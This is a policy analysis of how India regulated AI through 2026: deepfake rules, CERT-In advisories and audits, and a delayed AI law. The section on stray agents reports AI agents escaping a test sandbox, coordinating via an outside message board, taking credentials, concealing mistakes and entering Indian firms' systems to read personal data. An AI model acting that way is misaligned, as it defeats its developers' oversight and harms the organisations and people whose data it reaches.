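In December 2025 the government expected sectoral regulators and existing laws, including the Information Technology Act and the data protection law, to handle most problems with AI, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The harms it named included bias, discrimination, exclusion and a lack of transparency, all of which can come from ordinary AI systems. EconoTimes' summary does not mention loss of control, which the AI Governance Guidelines had listed six weeks earlier.

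The government made one binding rule around the time of the summit, on deepfakes. In February it amended the rules for online platforms to define AI-generated content and tighten the deadline for removing it. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports that platforms such as X and Instagram must take such content down within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. The amendments exempt routine editing and good-faith educational work. The government later proposed labels that stay visible while the content is on screen. These rules could protect people from faked videos, but they don't limit what any AI model can do.

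### Mythos and the first warnings

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, initially for defensive cybersecurity. Frontier models make finding and exploiting software flaws easier, faster and cheaper. Who gets access first matters a great deal, because a bank can use a model to find and repair its own weaknesses, while a criminal could use the same model to break in.

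On 26 April the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the MeitY agency that responds to cyberattacks on Indian networks, issued the advisory "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks". CERT-In rated it high severity and addressed it to organisations, small businesses and individuals. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Risk Defence*, a legal commentary, argues that preparation for AI incidents was becoming a baseline compliance expectation. An advisory does not create a legal duty, but the commentary may prove right if regulators later use this one to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

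CERT-In (2026) followed on 25 May with a 38-page blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks. Most of it covers ordinary cyber defence, such as incident response and continuous security testing, and one chapter covers adopting AI securely. The law firm JSA (2026) traces CERT-In's authority to section 70B of the Information Technology Act, which lets the agency issue both directions and guidance. The Act makes it an offence to disobey a direction but not to ignore guidance.

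Both documents respond to a severe risk from frontier AI, which brings them closer to frontier safety than anything in the summit declaration. They address that risk by protecting possible victims. A power company that patches its software quickly will suffer less from an AI-assisted attack, even if nobody in India has tested the model used in it.

### Warnings from the financial sector

The Reserve Bank of India's Financial Stability Report identified AI as a new form of operational risk, which is the risk of losses from failures in systems, staff or procedures. *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns*, an August 2026 Business Standard column by Lalitagauri Kulkarni, connects this warning to frontier models.

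Kulkarni's main example is from June, when the United States imposed export controls on two later Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both. Less than two weeks later, more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions regained access, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and agreed to work more closely with US authorities.

An Indian bank could have concluded from this that attackers might one day obtain such a model, and that a foreign government could cut the bank off from a model its defences relied on. Kulkarni worries that a single company held so much cyber capability and asks whether governments should license access to it. The column also calls for Indian institutions that can assess frontier models and decide when they are safe enough for Indian conditions.

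By September the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, was also warning that AI could enable cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation (Chatterjee, 2026, *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*). Neither warning was a rule, though the Reserve Bank can turn its concern into requirements for the banks it supervises. It has no seat on AIGEG, where it could press for wider action.

### The change of position on a law

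The government's position began to change months before Vaishnaw's October remarks, though EconoTimes presents those remarks as the change. In April, unnamed officials expected AIGEG to press for a legal framework for AI companies. In June, Vaishnaw said publicly that the current technology law long predated AI's rapid rise and that India might need a new framework.

S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, told reporters on 3 July that existing provisions had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He said officials could prepare a draft, but he would not predict when a law might appear. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) links the rethink to cyber threats as well as deepfakes.

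Later that month Krishnan gave a reason that did concern frontier AI. According to Prokerala, he said the United States, once the loudest voice against regulation, was now regulating access to certain frontier models, which showed how thinking had evolved. He was presumably referring to the June export controls.

On 21 September, amid international calls to pause AI development, sources at the IT ministry said India saw no reason to hold back because much of its work was on applications for its own people, while the calls mostly targeted frontier models. Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026) reports that the government was also tightening the norms for reporting cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. The sources noted that organisations already had to report such incidents. CERT-In's April 2022 directions, which covered attacks on AI systems, had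 given them six hours to do so.

The ministry's distinction is a reasonable argument against a pause, since stopping work on a crop-advice app would do nothing about a dangerous model in California. But it is a weak reason to leave frontier safety to others, because attackers can use a frontier model against a country that has never built one.

Indian specialists disagreed about what this implied. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured called for an independent regulator that could demand tests of frontier models, investigate incidents and delay unsafe releases. He specialises in AI testing, so he has some stake in the outcome. Chetan Mangalwedhe of TalentiFi-X argued that India mostly deploys other countries' models and that a blanket law would burden start-ups. He preferred binding rules for uses such as hiring, credit and insurance.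 He wanted standards for the models themselves to be voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains one at frontier scale or a deployed system causes systemic harm in India.

The obvious weakness of Mangalwedhe's second condition is that it delays binding rules for models until the systemic harm has happened. But he and Padmanabhuni agreed that India needed independent testing, which neither a pause nor a faster reporting deadline would provide. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) considered wider adoption and its consequences a more immediate concern for India than frontier AI. Other experts wanted India to write its own rules on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other AI risks instead of copying an American pact, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026).

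### Stray agents in Indian systems

By then an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had alarmed the industry. OpenAI agents escaped the sandbox meant to isolate them during testing, coordinated through an external message board, and then accessed credentials (passwords or digital keys) linked to Hugging Face. In September OpenAI also disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, including some in which models concealed mistakes or acquired credentials without authorisation.

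On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission cited Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face in calling for proper regulation and guardrails, according to Business Standard. The United States and China had agreed in late September to set up a channel to communicate about AI safety and incidents. Shrivastava objected to the two countries shaping safety rules by themselves and wanted India and others to take part in the discussions that led to regulation.

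A week later, CERT-In reported that India had also had cases. Its critical warning, dated 15 October on the *Advisories* page, describes two kinds of incident. In the first, AI developers told CERT-In that models they were evaluating on the internet had gone beyond their assigned tasks and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. The models got in with credentials exposed in public code and application settings, or through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. They then read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

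None of the affected organisations had noticed the access. In each case, CERT-In learned of it only because the developer reviewed its own records and chose to report it. Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) rightly gave this point prominence, because the Indian authorities might never have found out about an incident that a developer missed or chose not to report.

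In the second kind, criminals deliberately used open-source tools that run AI agents to attack Indian organisations for money. CERT-In found that these tools cut the time between first entry and final damage from days to a few hours. Some victims who fixed only part of the problem suffered a larger attack within days.

The weaknesses were conventional in both cases, as Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) also stresses, and defenders already know how to fix problems such as an exposed password. But the first kind of incident, unlike most of the second, is also a frontier-safety problem. Developers had lost control, in a limited sense, of models they were testing. Better passwords in India would have kept those models out of particular systems but would not have made them more likely to stay within their instructions.

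### What the audit guidelines require

On 4 November CERT-In published guidelines for security audits of organisations' AI systems. They cover government and private bodies in every sector. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) describes the main demands:

- Organisations classify each AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk. The factors include how autonomous the system is, how sensitive its data are and whether anyone can reverse the damage.
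- They audit it across nine domains, including accountability, data quality, privacy, bias and explainability.
- They keep logs for 180 days, with synchronised clocks, so that investigators can reconstruct events.
- They report AI-related security incidents to CERT-In within six hours.

A tool that summarises a bank's internal memos would probably fall into one of the lower tiers. An agent that can approve loans or move money without a person checking would rank higher, and its audits would need to be more thorough, frequent and independent.

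It is less clear whether organisations have to comply. Business Standard describes the reporting deadline and the audits as requirements, and CERT-In gives small firms and start-ups no exemption for high-risk and critical systems. But Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) points out that the document specifies no legal provision, start date or penalty. The six-hour deadline and the 180-day logs match CERT-In's binding directions of 2022, so those parts are probably mandatory anyway. The four tiers and nine domains look more like guidance.

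The six-hour deadline would have made little difference in the cases CERT-In described in October, because an organisation cannot report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Requiring developers to tell CERT-In promptly when their models reach an Indian system would address the gap better, but the published accounts of the guidelines do not describe such a requirement.

Companies that rent foreign models may also struggle to meet the guidelines' demand that training data be traceable and open to independent verification. An Indian insurer using an American model usually cannot inspect that data, so it would have to get the developer's cooperation or limit its audit to its own settings, prompts and records.

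Most of the nine audit domains that Business Standard lists concern ordinary security, privacy and fairness. The audit's attention to autonomy is relevant to frontier models, and good logs would help investigators work out what an agent had done outside its instructions. But an organisation could complete the audit without asking whether the underlying model can help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid.

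On 20 November, CERT-In issued another critical advisory on the subject. About half of it concerns payment fraud, in which attackers alter business records so that a normal approval process pays the wrong person. In the other half, CERT-In reports finding AI-driven tools being used to attack companies, government organisations and universities. The tools could analyse a newly released software update, identify the flaw it fixed and quickly prepare an attack on anyone who had not yet installed the update.

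The government was also considering a more drastic response to foreign frontier models. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported on 9 November that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. That would reduce the risk of a foreign supplier seeing sensitive data or withdrawing access, but it could also leave those sectors with weaker tools. In June, Balaraman Ravindran had expected India to depend on foreign models to defend itself against AI-assisted attacks.

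### The overdue consultation paper

On 8 October, a day after Shrivastava's remarks, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes him as saying he would "request the department" to produce it, which suggests little of the paper had been written. Krishnan had said in July that the ministry would start looking at regulation, so officials had probably done some groundwork.

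Vaishnaw said the most important subject would be safety "related to AI use". He spoke at length about deepfakes and also mentioned skills and making sure nobody was left behind. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) also lists psychological risks, and The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) also lists harm to users. Vaishnaw expected companies to take primary responsibility for managing the risks and wanted a "techno-legal" approach, in which technical tools would do part of the work of legislation.

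This was mainly a plan to protect users. "Safety" could also cover severe harm from frontier models, but in his reported remarks that day, Vaishnaw did not commit the paper to testing models or restricting their release.

His language became stronger over the next two weeks. Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reports that on 8 October he said AI must be regulated. On 23 October, at a conference organised by the broadcaster NDTV, he said the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The consultation paper was now due in the "coming weeks". He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI rapidly but proposed no obligations for them.

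He also urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, and called for human oversight across AI systems and their uses. These proposals are closer to frontier safety than anything reported from his 8 October speech, but he was asking other governments to act and did not assign the work to an Indian body.

The month passed without a paper. On 6 December, four weeks after the original deadline, Hindustan Times reported that MeitY had attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper also mentioned global concern about AI and encryption. The explanation is plausible, since a paper drafted in October with deepfakes as its main example could easily have looked inadequate by December. A short delay would be worthwhile if officials were adding a serious section on frontier models. But officials use a consultation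 paper only to ask questions, and the government could revise its proposals after hearing the answers. Shrivastava said in October that AI was changing from week to week, so waiting for the technology to settle could delay the paper for a long time.

The table sets out what each measure does, including those that the government had not adopted by early December.

| Date (2026) | Measure | Legal force | Who it covers | Main subject |
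|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Rules on AI-generated content | Binding | Online platforms | Deepfakes |
| 26 April | CERT-In advisory | Advice | Organisations, small firms, individuals | Attacks using frontier AI |
| 25 May | CERT-In blueprint | Advice | Organisations | Ordinary cyber defence against AI-assisted attacks |
| By August | Reserve Bank's Financial Stability Report | Warning | Financial sector | AI as an operational risk |
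| 15 October | CERT-In advisory | Advice | Indian organisations | Stray AI agents and criminal attacks |
| 4 November | CERT-In audit guidelines | Unclear, apart from existing duties | Government and private bodies using AI | Ordinary security, privacy and fairness |
| 20 November | CERT-In advisory | Advice | Indian organisations | Payment fraud and AI-assisted attacks |
| Under consideration | Preference for Indian models | None yet | Defence, aerospace and other critical sectors | Dependence on foreign frontier models |
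| Overdue | Consultation paper | None | Public and industry, as respondents | Safe use, deepfakes and user harm |

Only the February rules are both new and clearly binding, and they do not concern frontier safety. CERT-In came closest with its three advisories, but it asked Indian organisations to defend themselves and placed no known duty on frontier developers.

### Mythos, Hugging Face or the summit?

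The incidents of 2026 explain some of these measures much better than others. The link is clearest for the October advisory, which CERT-In wrote about specific intrusions that developers had disclosed. Mythos probably had a large influence on the April advisory, which CERT-In issued with "frontier AI" in the title in the same month that Anthropic unveiled the model.

CERT-In's general audit guidelines of 2025 already listed audits of AI systems among the specialised services auditors could provide, as another Mondaq commentary shows, so CERT-In would probably have produced more detailed guidance eventually. The new guidelines appeared less than three weeks after the October advisory, so the intrusions may have hastened them, but work on a document covering nine audit domains very likely began before the advisory.

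The government changed its position on a law for several reasons. Deepfakes had worried it since before the summit, and in June Vaishnaw complained that the existing law was old. Mythos and the American export controls came before Krishnan's July remarks, and he used the controls to argue that opinion had shifted. The attack on Hugging Face was still recent news in late September, so it may have come too late to influence the first statements in favour of a law. It more likely helped turn a general intention into a promise to publish a paper.

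Shrivastava's remarks are the most direct evidence for this explanation, because he named both incidents as reasons for regulation. He is a senior MeitY official, but he was not announcing the paper or explaining the minister's decision. Vaishnaw gave no reason for the change on 23 October, according to EconoTimes. MeitY's explanation for the delay in December suggests that advanced models were influencing the paper by then, whatever had prompted it.

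The alternative is that the summit had prepared the government to act on frontier risk. For a year it had brought officials together with developers and safety researchers, which may have made it easier for MeitY to understand Mythos when it appeared. Vaishnaw's emphasis in October on skills and inclusion also echoes the summit's themes. Hosting a global summit gave India more reason to expect the place in international safety talks that Shrivastava asked for.

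All of this is possible, but the timing suggests that the summit deserves little credit. In December 2025, with preparations well advanced, the government still told Parliament that it didn't need a general AI law. In February it led negotiations on a declaration that named no severe risk. If the preparations had persuaded ministers that frontier models required legislation, the summit was a good opportunity to say so. Vaishnaw's appeal to other governments for shared principles on evaluating AI came eight months later, even though he had hosted most of them at the summit.

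The companies' reports to CERT-In are not evidence of the summit's influence either. In New Delhi, companies promised usage statistics and language tests, not disclosure of incidents. Some developers may have known whom to call because they had met Indian officials at the summit, but any large company could have found CERT-In, which publishes its contact details for reporting incidents.

Nobody is publicly known to have credited the summit, AIGEG or TPEC with any of these measures. IANS's report of Vaishnaw's October promise mentions a governance group, an expert committee and a safety institute only as proposals in the AI Governance Guidelines, although MeitY had created the first two six months earlier. The two committees may still have discussed the subject in private, since Vaishnaw chairs AIGEG and Krishnan chairs TPEC. CERT-In could act without them because it already had its legal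 powers, staff and a reporting system before India offered to host the summit. It would almost certainly have responded to Mythos and the stray agents even if the summit had been held elsewhere.
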